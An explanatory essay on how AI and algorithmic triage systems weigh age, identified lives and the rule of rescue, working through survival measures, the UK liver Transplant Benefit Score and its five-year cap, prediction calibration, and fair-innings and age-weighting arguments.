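# Age, identified lives and the rule of rescue in AI triage decisions

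## What an AI triage system decides, and when it might not maximize survival

Triage is the sorting of patients by priority when staff cannot treat all of them at once, or must leave some untreated. Emergency departments do it routinely, armies do it after battles, and transplant agencies do it more slowly when they allocate donated organs. Software now does part of this sorting. Triage and allocation systems are usually designed to save as many lives, or years of life, as the available beds, staff and organs allow. Many people think they should sometimes make exceptions, such as favouring a child, or favouring a publicly known patient over future patients who have not yet been identified. The people who build or approve the software have to decide whether it should make these exceptions.

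Suppose an intensive-care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it, an 8-year-old and a 68-year-old. The bed would raise the child's chance of survival from 30% to 75%, and the older patient's from 30% to 80%. A system that maximizes the expected number of survivors would give the bed to the 68-year-old, but many people would give it to the child.

The survival baseline is the rule that maximizes expected survival by giving the resource to the patient with the greatest survival benefit, meaning predicted survival with the resource minus predicted survival without it. Here the child's benefit is 45 percentage points and the other patient's is 50. Deliberately choosing the child is a departure, a choice to accept less expected survival for the sake of another value, and it loses 0.05 of an expected life. A faulty prediction that sends the bed to the wrong patient also lowers expected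 survival, but it is an error rather than a departure because nobody chose to accept that loss.

Treating the worst-off first is an older triage rule than maximizing survival. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) recounts that Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s, had his teams start with the most dangerously wounded and ignore rank. This works well when everyone will eventually get treatment and the danger lies in waiting. When some patients will go without, the sickest may gain the least from a bed, so the two rules can conflict. People disagree about whether triage should ignore age, as Larrey's teams ignored rank, or treat it as a claim on the bed in its own right.

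### Age, identifiability and rescue

Someone who picks the child because of her age might say that she has had less life, or that she has more of it to lose. Neither reason depends on knowing the patients. Both apply equally to a rule written a year ahead about 8-year-olds and 68-year-olds in general, and neither applies if both patients are 40.

Identifiability is a different reason, and it favours neither patient in the original case, since both are known and in the same unit. Suppose instead that the 68-year-old is replaced by someone who has not arrived. The staff know from experience that if they hold the bed overnight, a patient with a slightly larger survival benefit will probably need it. The child is then an identified life, a particular known person who will die without help. The expected patient is a statistical life, because staff can foresee a death in a group without knowing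 whose it will be. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced these terms in 1968, and *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) quotes his best-known illustration. A six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, and the public floods the post office with coins for her. But if the same public hears that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will decline and a few more people will die preventable deaths, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks".

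The bioethicist Albert Jonsen named the rule of rescue in *Bentham in a box* (1986), an article about assessing medical technology. "Our moral response to the imminence of death demands that we rescue the doomed," he wrote, comparing artificial hearts and transplant teams to ropes thrown to the drowning. *How Do Medicalization and Rescue Fantasy Prevent Healthy Dying?* (Hetzler and Dugdale, 2018) quotes the passage. Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, applies the rule to budgets, where it means that saving people in need here and now may justify great expense even when spending the same money on prevention would avert many more deaths.

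The rule of rescue requires a known person who is close to death, and it draws attention away from the harm to others. It would fully apply if the child already had the bed and was failing, and her doctors wanted to keep her there for three more weeks to try a last treatment with a small chance of success. During those weeks, the unit would turn away several patients who would each have needed the bed for a few days. The opening case is not a rescue in this sense, or at least the rule does not settle it, because both patients are close to death and people feel the urge to rescue both. Whether anyone ought to act on that urge is disputed. *The rule of rescue* (McKie and Richardson, 2003) offers both a utilitarian defence of the rule and an objection from fairness.

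The standard examples mix these three reasons together. Schelling's girl is young, known and near death, as was Jessica McClure, the toddler who fell into a Texas well in 1987. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reports that the public sent her family over $700,000, and notes that the same sum spent on preventive care might have saved hundreds of children. Strong feelings about a case like hers are poor evidence for any one of the three reasons. A designer who responds to those feelings by writing "children first" into a system may be acting on the wrong reason.

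### Four kinds of system

How a departure could enter a triage system, and who could spot it there, depends a good deal on how the system works.

A fixed scoring formula ranks patients from a few observations, using a rule that people wrote and can read. Transplant agencies rely on such formulas. In the United States, a score called MELD, computed mostly from blood tests, ranks most adults waiting for a liver by their risk of dying soon, and the transplant team then accepts or declines the organ. Emergency departments use a less rigid tool, the Emergency Severity Index, in which a nurse assigns each patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Vital signs are its only objective data. ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023) describes it as the most common triage tool in the country and says it relies heavily on the operator's intuition. A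 departure from maximizing survival is easiest to see in these kinds of systems, because it would have to appear as extra points or as a line in the rule.

A machine-learned risk predictor also produces a number, but a computer has fitted the formula to the records of past patients. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) studied one such tool in three US emergency departments, over 170,723 visits. The tool uses data that staff routinely collect on arrival to estimate a patient's risk of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. From these risks it recommends a triage level from 1 to 5 and shows the nurse an explanation, and the nurse may follow or ignore the recommendation. Its inputs include age, sex, vital signs, chief complaint and existing medical problems. Using age in this way is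 consistent with the survival baseline, because age helps to predict what will happen to a patient and does not make one patient's survival worth more than another's.

Predictors of this kind can do well. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a two-month study of nearly 50,000 visits to seven New York hospitals, in which a model forecast who would need admission. Adding the nurses' own forecasts brought no significant gain in accuracy. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, 2026) pooled four studies of adults and found a score of 0.874, which means that if one patient deteriorates and another does not, the model rates the right one as riskier about 87% of the time. The evidence on children is much thinner. The review had only two studies of them, and it recommends trials across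 several hospitals before routine use. For a unit choosing between an 8-year-old and a 68-year-old, a gap of five percentage points may therefore well be smaller than the error in the child's estimate.

Another family of systems consists of language models asked for a recommendation, which the public began using before hospitals did. OpenAI says that 40 million users a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?* (Weinstock, 2026). In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, a product dedicated to such questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants, and found that it rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar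 and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for physicians on triage and found that its mistakes tended towards caution. Emergency rooms are now starting to try chatbots for deciding whom to see first, according to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026).

The person who asks a language model makes the final decision, whether they are a physician or someone at home. Free-text answers are also hard to check, so *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category instead of writing prose. The best got 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases right. Bontrup concludes that such models should not replace existing triage software, though they could shorten its questionnaires by recognizing emergencies early. Most of this testing measures accuracy on one patient at a time. When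 a user asks a language model to choose between two patients, the answer also depends on whatever ranking of a child against a pensioner it picked up in training, which usually nobody has written down.

AI agents carry out triage steps themselves. Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites, after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, according to Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. Many callers therefore reach the software before a nurse. Agents for use in the field are still being tested. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest in finding and assessing casualties, and a University of Maryland team won $1.5 million with drones and four-legged Spot robots, as Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge,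 vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*. Robots that would drag the wounded to safety and inject drugs are further off. DARPA had only begun to look for them in May, according to Peck (2026), in *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties*. People, rather than these agents, still allocate intensive-care beds and organs, and Lazarus (2026), in *AI in organ transplantation should assist, not decide*, argues that people should stay accountable for those decisions however fast an algorithm can rank the candidates.

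### Why automation sharpens an old question

Letting a person overrule an AI triage system is a weaker safeguard than one might expect. Nurses had full authority to overrule the tool that Levin and colleagues studied, but the sorting of thousands of patients still shifted after it went live. The share of visits in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed.

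A preference for children programmed into a triage system applies in every case that fits it, whereas a clinician with the same preference acts on it one patient at a time. A loss of 0.05 of a life looks negligible in a single choice, but it comes to about 50 lives over a thousand such choices. Small error rates also add up when people do the triage. Basu cites a 2023 audit of the Emergency Severity Index at the health system Kaiser Permanente, covering 5.3 million adult visits. Staff rated patients as less urgent than they were in 3.3% of visits, a total of 176,131.

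Biases in human triage do not fully cancel out. In the same audit, staff underrated Black patients about 19% more often than white patients. Still, nurses differ, and one nurse's habits affect only the patients she sees. Software may repeat the same errors across many more patients, even when hospitals use models from different makers. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, had six language models triage 475 nurse–patient conversations turn by turn, and the models agreed with each other more than with the correct answer. A hospital that buys a second model to check the first may therefore miss errors that both models make.

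Automation also makes a preference measurable. A counterfactual test runs the system twice on cases that differ in one detail and checks whether the result changes. This wouldn't work with a nurse, who would remember the first case. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas ran such tests with real emergency records, as Alexander describes. They paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, asked AI models whom to see first, and then changed a single detail. Over 221,556 tests, one stigmatizing label in the record was enough to move some high-risk patients down the queue. The same design would work with a patient's age, or with a name and a photograph.

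Somebody then has to choose in advance. When a hospital writes its rule, the 8-year-old and the 68-year-old are both statistical lives, because neither has fallen ill yet. Verweij points out that when officials set a budget, many of the patients it will serve are unidentified, which makes a standing rule in favour of identified people odd. Leaving the matter out of the rule is also a choice, since a survival formula will still rank patients by survival and a language model will rank them however its training led it to. Case-by-case judgement has some merit, because a clinician at the bedside can respond to things that no rule lists, as with the patient Basu worries about, who can say only that she feels "just off".

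Before a designer or an ethics board can say which departures to allow, if any, it has to work through roughly these choices:

1. What to count as survival: lives, life-years, or QALYs (quality-adjusted life-years, each equal to one year in full health). Counted in life-years, the child in the opening case would almost certainly win with no departure at all.
2. Whether age should matter beyond what it predicts about survival.
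3. Whether children have a claim of their own, separate from any general preference for the younger patient.
4. Whether a known patient should count for more than an unknown one with the same prospects.
5. What staff should do when a family, a newspaper or a minister appeals for one named patient.
6. How much weight to give to what the public says it wants.
7. Whether emergency protocols and discrimination law permit the departure.
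8. How to write it: as an age weight that multiplies a patient's survival benefit, as a tie-breaker for near-equal cases, or as a reserve of beds or organs for a defined group, and with what limit on the price.
9. If a language model is involved, what it chooses without instructions, and whether it follows the rule once it has one.
10. How to check, after the system goes into use, that it keeps to what the board decided.

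## Choosing the survival measure

The choice of survival measure often determines whether a younger or an older patient gets priority, even if no one has discussed age. An instruction to "maximize expected survival" could mean several things. A hospital might count the patients who leave alive, or those who are still alive one or five years later. It might instead add up the years they go on to live (life-years gained), or weight each of those years by the patient's health (QALYs).

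In the opening case, the 68-year-old's survival benefit was 50 points and the 8-year-old's was 45. If those figures refer to leaving hospital alive, the older patient goes first. But if 15% of patients like the 68-year-old die within a year of going home, and hardly any children do, the older patient's benefit measured at one year falls to 42.5 points and the child goes first. The child's lead is much larger in life-years. If a child who recovers lives another 70 years and the older patient another 15, the bed gives the child an expected 31.5 years (0.45 × 70) and the older patient 7.5 (0.50 × 15). Each of these choices follows the survival baseline under a different definition of survival, so none is a departure from it.

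The general formula needs two curves for each patient. Let S₁(t) be the predicted probability of being alive at time t with the resource, and S₀(t) the probability without it. A rule that counts lives at some horizon h uses

benefit = S₁(h) − S₀(h).

A rule that counts time uses the area between the two curves up to the horizon,

benefit = ∫₀ʰ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt,

which is the expected time alive within the horizon with the resource, minus the expected time alive without it. Anything that happens after h adds nothing.

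The horizon can therefore change who ranks first. Suppose every child who survives lives exactly 70 more years and every older survivor exactly 15. At a five-year horizon, the older patient leads by 2.5 expected years to 2.25. The child ranks first only once the horizon passes about 16 years and eight months. A committee that picks a 10-year horizon would therefore give the bed to the older patient, while one that picks 20 years would give it to the child.

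QALYs multiply each year of life by a quality weight between 0 and 1, which can work for or against people in poor health. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, point out that quality adjustment gives disabled people lower priority. If treatment would give two 40-year-olds 20 more years each, and one has a lasting disability with a weight of 0.7, that patient gains 14 QALYs and the other gains 20. But the same adjustment helps patients whose poor health the treatment would cure. Someone with unbearable itching from liver disease might live five years with or without a transplant. If the transplant raises the weight from 0.4 to 0.9, it adds 2.5 QALYs but no life-years. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven British liver-patient groups asked the transplant service to count quality of life on the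 waiting list, and one patient described an itch so constant that sleep was almost impossible.

### The UK liver score

Britain has used a survival measure with a fixed horizon to allocate livers since March 2018. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose the recipient by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). NHS Blood and Transplant, the agency that runs organ allocation, replaced this system with a national list. It ranks most adults on the list by a Transplant Benefit Score each time a liver becomes available from a donor who has died by brain-stem criteria.

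The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), bases the score on 16 facts about the patient, including age, and six about the donor. Two statistical models use these facts to estimate the patient's survival over five years. M1 estimates survival on the waiting list, and M2 estimates survival after a transplant with the liver on offer. The score is M2 minus M1, in days, which is the area formula with h set at five years. The patient with the highest score is offered the liver.

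The charities' statement cites a modelling study by Attia and colleagues (2024) of how age affects the score. They took blood results and ages from 1,808 patients whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002, filled in the remaining details with representative synthetic data, and calculated scores. The scores of older and younger patients were far apart, even though both groups had a median of 56 on UKELD, the standard British measure of liver disease severity.

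| Median, in days | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Second row minus first | 1,336 | 712 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

(The last two rows differ slightly because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians.)

The score credits no one with more than five years, or about 1,826 days. With a transplant, both groups come within 260 days of this limit, so their M2 values differ little and nearly all of the gap comes from M1. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its designers had presented predicting survival after transplant as its main advantage. The limit also caps younger patients' scores. Even if a transplant guaranteed five full years, the median younger patient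 would score only 965 days (1,826 minus 861), while three-quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116.

The years that the cap leaves out could easily reverse the order. Suppose that 85% of both groups are alive five years after a transplant, that nobody is alive at five years without one, and that survivors then live another 25 years if they are younger and 12 if they are older. The lifetime gain is then about 23 years for the younger patient and 14 for the older. The second assumption overstates the younger group's gain, because some of them would survive without a transplant. But even if one in five of them lived just as long without a transplant, the group's gain would still be about 18 years. The remaining lifespans are only illustrative, but the order doesn't depend much on them. The older group's lead within the five years is 624 days. Under the original assumptions, that lead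 would disappear if younger survivors lived about two years longer than older survivors after the five years.

Attia and colleagues also found that an older patient could score high enough to expect an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum severity for joining the waiting list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not prioritize by age in this way.

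In November 2023, the *Financial Times* reported the case of one of the people affected, Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She learned of the score by accident, and found that her doctors could not override it and she could not appeal. The newspaper also quoted a liver specialist, Palak Trivedi, as saying that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. This was an exaggeration. The agency told Narayanan and colleagues that over three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, and another 285 through other routes.

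### Why five years, and what the score achieved

In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group wrote that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The designers kept the cap because they had only five-year data available.

Lengthening the five-year window is harder than critics sometimes suggest. Surgeons can follow transplanted patients for decades, but hardly anyone stays on a waiting list that long. In *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), the methods paper for the score's first major update, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians reported that few patients were still waiting after two years, so the M1 curve was unreliable well inside the five-year window. They replaced it with one built from published studies. The old practice of giving livers to the sickest had also distorted the records, because transplantation removed patients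 from the waiting-list data just when their risk of death was high. A model that treated them as ordinary survivors would have overestimated survival on the waiting list. A lifetime measure would need more guesswork of this kind, particularly for the young, but a rough estimate of the years after the fifth still seems better than counting them as zero.

The case for the score is that fewer people died waiting. Allen and colleagues found that waiting-list mortality fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, that survival from the date of listing improved, and that survival after transplant did not worsen. The group that designed the scheme had instructions to find the system with the fewest deaths on the list and the longest survival from registration. Attia and colleagues acknowledge that death rates on the list also evened out across age groups. If younger patients can usually survive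 a longer wait, that is some reason to make them wait longer.

The score's contribution is less clear. The agency moved from regional to national sharing on the same day, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this and a better estimate of need explain the improvement. Later results are mixed. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of listing ranged from 6% to 12% across the years since the launch, compared with 10% to 11% before it. The period since the launch includes the pandemic.

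The two aims can also conflict. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), the results paper that accompanied the update, statisticians replayed a year of real donors and patients under 14 versions of the score. The version with the fewest deaths or removals had 42 and yielded 3,725 patient-years. Another had 51 and yielded 4,131. The working group recommended a version with 48 deaths or removals and 3,886 patient-years to replace the existing score, which had 49 and 4,086. It had ruled out the existing score because patients with liver cancer made up 21% of the list but came top for only 5% of livers. Whether the recommendation gave up survival for fairer access for cancer patients depends on the measure. The recommended version had one fewer death or removal than the existing score, but it yielded 200 fewer patient-years, a loss of about 5%.

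Younger patients again fared worse in the same simulations. Under the recommended version, 39% of registered patients aged 17 to 29 received a transplant, compared with 51% in the real allocation that year. The share for patients in their sixties rose from 55% to 63%. The working group attributed the shift to the cancer patients being older.

For two patients alike in everything else, the original score predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) reported this in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. According to a reader's summary under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, defenders of the score replied in the journal that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also said that the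 score had reduced deaths on the list. The first point could justify ranking some cancer patients lower, but it doesn't explain why adding cancer to a patient's record should lengthen predicted survival. More likely, the designers had fitted separate models to cancer and non-cancer patients from different data, and nobody had checked one against the other.

### Where the score stands now

The agency updated the score's estimates on 4 October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. Neither change altered the five-year cap. A formal review followed, and its committee presented draft recommendations to patients in September 2025. They included an appeals process, a tool for patients to calculate their own scores, and a simpler score based on need that would include quality of life. In its response, *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support welcomed another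 proposal, that the new scheme should not use age as an "unadjusted variable". The charity supports people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease usually diagnosed before 40.

The committee has since finished, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. But in July 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant's public page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use. In December 2026 the agency gave children higher priority for adult donor organs, but the change applied to hearts (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). The agency therefore appears to be still using the 2022 version of the score, including its cap, to rank liver patients in late 2026.

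Switching to a score based on need may change little, since the present score already measures mostly need. How the new score estimates need matters more. The two age groups in Edinburgh had the same median UKELD, which is based on blood tests, but M1 predicted that the younger group would live more than three times as long as the older group without a transplant. If that prediction is right, a switch to UKELD alone would send some livers to people who could have waited, and more of the older patients would die on the list.

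### Whether to leave age out

Age can enter a triage system as a predictor of survival or as something valued in itself. Two patients of different ages whose survival curves are identical, both with and without the resource, get the same score if age is only a predictor and different scores if the system applies an age weight. Whether fairness requires such a weight is a separate question from over how long a period to count survival.

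The argument for keeping age as a predictor is that the estimates get worse without it. If a model couldn't distinguish the two groups in the table, and the groups were equal in size, it would predict about 562 days without a transplant for everyone. It would then rank older patients who have less than nine months to live as if they had a year and a half. Removing age also doesn't fully remove its influence, because the other inputs to the liver score include kidney function, earlier abdominal surgery and type of liver disease, which all tend to vary with age. Narayanan and colleagues say that dropping sensitive variables from a model is usually ineffective and often counterproductive, though they concede that it is easier to defend to non-experts.

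The reply is that a predictor can introduce an age preference that nobody has approved. This fairly describes the liver score. Nobody decided that people over 60 should come first, but a prediction about waiting that seemed reasonable, combined with a five-year cap, put them there. With a lifetime horizon, the same predictor would favour the young, perhaps very strongly, again without anyone having approved it.

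Both sides have a point, but the reply is in effect an objection to the horizon. In the liver score, most of the harm comes from the cap, which affects the ranking through the age variable. It seems best to keep age in the model, choose the horizon openly as a policy that affects age groups differently, and publish the ranking under at least two horizons. The choice matters little if the same patients come first under both, but otherwise the board is deciding between age groups and should say so. Narayanan and colleagues also suggest constraining the system so that the ages of recipients roughly match what society thinks right. If this constraint lowers expected survival on the chosen measure, it departs from maximising survival, and the board can calculate the loss.

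Reading the list of inputs won't reveal the problem, and the fitted numbers may not either. In the original M1 model for patients without cancer, the hazard ratio for age was 0.85. Taken alone, this would mean that older patients died at a lower rate on the waiting list, the opposite of what the Edinburgh study found in the score's predictions. The agency's statisticians warned against reading such figures in isolation when a factor also interacts with others. It is safer to run realistic patients through the whole system. Meredith found the pattern herself this way, using a web calculator built by the team of Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist.

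### How accurate the predictions need to be

All of these measures depend on predictions. In their October 2026 review, Ashour and El-Banna pooled four studies of adults and reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.874 for AI triage. The AUC measures how often a model rates a patient who deteriorates as riskier than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

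A hospital can't assume that it will get the average score of 0.874 with its own patients, because results vary considerably between studies. The review's 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, runs from 0.803 to 0.922. In the four studies that compared AI-assisted models directly with an alternative, the AI-assisted models scored 0.065 to 0.120 higher. In the two studies of children, scores were between 0.85 and 0.99.

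For allocation, however, AUC is the wrong measure because it depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Halving every predicted risk of death would leave the AUC unchanged. Survival benefit is a difference between two probabilities, so the probabilities themselves must be accurate, or calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk of dying do die.

In the opening case, the model estimates the child's chance of survival without the bed at 30%. If the true figure is 20%, the child's benefit is 55 points rather than 45, and the child should go first even under a rule that counts only lives. An error like this that affected only children would barely change an AUC calculated mostly from adults. The British cancer anomaly was the same type of failure. A model may rank patients correctly within the cancer group and within the non-cancer group, but still rank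 one group wrongly against the other.

The four adult studies predicted deterioration, which also differs from benefit. A patient who will almost certainly die with or without an intensive-care bed is at very high risk but gains almost nothing from the bed. To estimate benefit, a model needs a second prediction, of what would happen with the bed. Hospital records are a poor guide to that because doctors chose who got a bed. The liver score has faults, but it does include both predictions.

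Ashour and El-Banna found that studies of prediction models often reported calibration poorly and seldom tested the model at outside hospitals. They caution that a good AUC does not show that a model is better at the cut-off points where staff act, or that patients do better. Using assumed rates of illness and cut-offs, they project that AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. That trade-off might be worthwhile when deciding whom a doctor sees first, where a false alarm takes up some staff time, but a false alarm in assigning the last bed can lead to another patient's death. Before relying on a five-percentage-point gap between an 8-year-old and a 68-year-old, a hospital should check the calibration of survival predictions with and without the bed, separately for each age group.

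## Deciding whether age should count

After choosing a survival measure, a hospital may still want to give younger patients more priority than their predicted survival alone would justify. Some doctors may already do this informally. *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care* (2025) reports that chronological age was the only factor significantly associated with not getting an intensive-care bed, though it correlated only moderately with biological age (how far the body has aged). The doctors may have been favouring the young or using age as a rough guide to survival.

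A case with one bed and two patients helps to separate these motives. The bed would raise a 30-year-old woman's chance of survival by 0.30, and if she survives she will live another 50 years. It would raise a 75-year-old man's chance by 0.60, and if he survives he will live another 10. A hospital that maximizes survivors gives him the bed. A hospital that maximizes life-years gives it to her, because she gains an expected 15 years (0.30 × 50) and he gains 6 (0.60 × 10). Choosing her therefore departs from the hospital's goal only if that goal is to maximize survivors, and it then reduces the expected number of survivors by 0.30.

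Now suppose that the woman has another illness that would leave her only 10 years to live if she survives. She gains 3 expected years, so both measures favour the man. Anyone who still prefers her must think that having had less life is itself a reason to give her priority.

### Equal claims and fair innings

*The Value of Life* (Harris, 1985) argues for ignoring both age and life expectancy. On Harris's account, everyone who wants to go on living wants the same thing, the rest of their life, and hardly anyone knows how long that will be. They all value it equally, so each suffers the same injustice when others let them die. If fire trapped a class of students aged 17 to 55 and rescuers could reach only some of them, Harris thinks it would be invidious to choose by date of birth. On this view, people aged 25, 50 and 80 who all want to live have equal claims to a hospital bed, and the hospital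 should draw lots.

It should also draw lots between the 30-year-old and the 75-year-old. This goes further than Harris did, because his own examples assume that every patient has the same chance of benefiting. A coin toss also saves fewer lives on average, an expected 0.45 compared with 0.60 if the man gets the bed. A hospital could instead count the difference in survival benefit and ignore only the years that follow, in which case the man would get the bed without a draw.

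Harris admits that some cases are difficult for the equal-claim view. If one dialysis patient would live six months and another ten years, few people would toss a coin. But counting years is difficult to defend in other cases. If everyone lives to 70, it favours saving one 15-year-old, who would gain 55 years, over two 45-year-olds, who would gain 50 between them. Persad (2021), in *Against Exclusive Survivalism*, objects to tossing a coin for a ventilator between a 20-year-old and a 90-year-old with equal chances of survival. Bioethics Today's *Cherishing our Elderly and COVID Rationing* warns that committees unwilling to toss a coin between a 40-year-old and an 86-year-old will be tempted to pass off their ethical aims as clinical facts. This is a practical worry with software, where a few extra points for frailty could produce the desired ranking without anyone admitting to an age preference.

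Harris makes one exception to equal claims. He gives priority to people who have not had a fair innings, which he sets at about 70 years. In this view, someone who dies sooner suffers a further injustice, while someone who reaches 70 has had the years they were entitled to, and any more are a bonus. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes the same feeling that those who fall short have been cheated and those who go beyond are "living on borrowed time". Under Harris's exception, the 25-year-old and the 50-year-old both come before the 80-year-old, but neither comes before the other.

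Under a strict fair-innings rule, the 30-year-old woman gets the bed in both versions of the case. Harris would probably choose her if the two patients had equal chances. His exception is for patients who differ only in whether they have had a fair innings, so it is unclear whether he would extend it to someone who gains half as much from the bed.

Any age threshold gives arbitrary results near it, such as a 69-year-old getting priority over a 71-year-old. It also goes out of date as people live longer. *The Elephant in the Nursery* (Anderson, Zlotnik Shaul and Bianchi, 2024) puts the average Canadian lifespan at 79.5 years for men and 83 for women. If the threshold for a fair innings rose to 80, the 75-year-old man would not have had his, and a strict rule would require a lottery between him and the 30-year-old.

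Harris also worries that the threshold might slide to ever lower ages. A 30-year-old competing with a 40-year-old could argue that, compared with her, the 40-year-old has had a fair innings, and someone younger could say the same about her. One reply compares life to running a mile. If most people need seven minutes, allowing one runner four minutes and another three is no fairer to the first, because neither can finish. Harris answers that people also care how far they get. He would leave the boundary vague and prefer the younger patient only when no reasonable person would doubt that the older one is nearing old age and the younger one is not. A committee can apply a vague boundary, but a program needs either an age cutoff or an instruction to pass doubtful cases to people.

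A threshold can even favour the older patient if the aim is to get as many people as possible past it. Davies (2022), in *Healthcare Priorities*, cites an example from the philosophers Iwao Hirose and Greg Bognar in which such a rule, with the threshold at 70, would give a 69-year-old one more year rather than give a 20-year-old 49 more years. Designers can avoid this by basing priority on how long a patient has already lived.

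Another way to define a complete life is by what people do in it. *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* (Kuylen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a "life projects" principle, which favours young and middle-aged people so that they can finish projects such as raising children. It also puts the 25- and the 50-year-old ahead of the 80-year-old. Davies objects that people reach these goals at very different ages and that some never want them, and a triage system could hardly ask each patient whether their life felt complete.

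### More weight for people who have had less life

A graded rule needs no age threshold. Its premise is that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who would otherwise be worse off over their whole life. Someone who dies at 25 has had less life than someone who dies at 50, and much less than someone who dies at 80, so the weight given to saving a patient falls steadily with age. Anderson and colleagues, following Bognar, prefer this rule to fair innings.

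One way to write the rule is to let v(a) be the value of a life that ends at age a, where v rises with age but ever more slowly. If the bed raises a patient's chance of survival by p, and the patient would then live L more years,

weighted benefit = p × [v(a + L) − v(a)].

With v(a) = a, this is expected life-years. The square root of a is one example of a curve that favours earlier years. With that curve and the same p, compared with five more years for the 25-year-old, five more years count about 72% as much for the 50-year-old and about 58% as much for the 80-year-old.

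| Rule | The 30-year-old would live 50 more years | The 30-year-old would live 10 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Most expected survivors | 75-year-old (0.60 against 0.30) | 75-year-old (0.60 against 0.30) |
| Most expected life-years | 30-year-old (15 against 6) | 75-year-old (6 against 3) |
| Strict fair innings at 70 | 30-year-old | 30-year-old |
| Square-root weighting | 30-year-old (1.04 against 0.34) | 75-year-old (0.34 against 0.25) |
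| Equal claims | Draw lots | Draw lots |

The strict rule is hard to defend in the second version of the case because it would give the woman the bed even if that raised her chance of survival by only 0.01. Weighting avoids this, but someone has to choose the curve, and that choice can decide who gets the bed. With a logarithm instead of the square root, the woman would also get the bed in the second version, by a narrow margin.

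Williams (2001), in *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, would let the public set the weights. A researcher asks people to choose between two policies for two groups of equal size, with life expectancies of 78 and 73. The first policy adds two years to everybody's life, and the second adds four years to the shorter-lived group alone. The researcher then reduces the four years to three, then to two, and notes when each person switches to the first policy. Someone who still prefers the second policy at two years would deny the longer-lived group two extra years to narrow the gap, even though the shorter-lived group would gain the same under either policy. Williams would take the median person's answer as the guide.

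Asking people about the very young and the very old won't reveal which kind of age priority they want. Davies points out that choosing a 25-year-old over an 80-year-old is consistent with two policies. Giving the old low priority ranks the 25- and 50-year-old equally, with the 80-year-old below them. Giving the young high priority ranks the 25-year-old first, with the 50- and 80-year-old equal below. Counting age only when the gap is large gives no consistent ranking if all three arrive together, because the 25-year-old would rank above the 80-year-old while the 50-year-old tied with both.

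### Planning for a whole life

Daniels (1983), in *Justice between Age Groups*, asks how one person would spread a fixed lifetime budget of health care over youth, middle age and old age. This person chooses behind a "veil of ignorance", a device of the philosopher John Rawls, without knowing their own age, health, income or aims in life. According to Daniels's theory, called the prudential lifespan account, whatever this person would prudently choose is fair between age groups.

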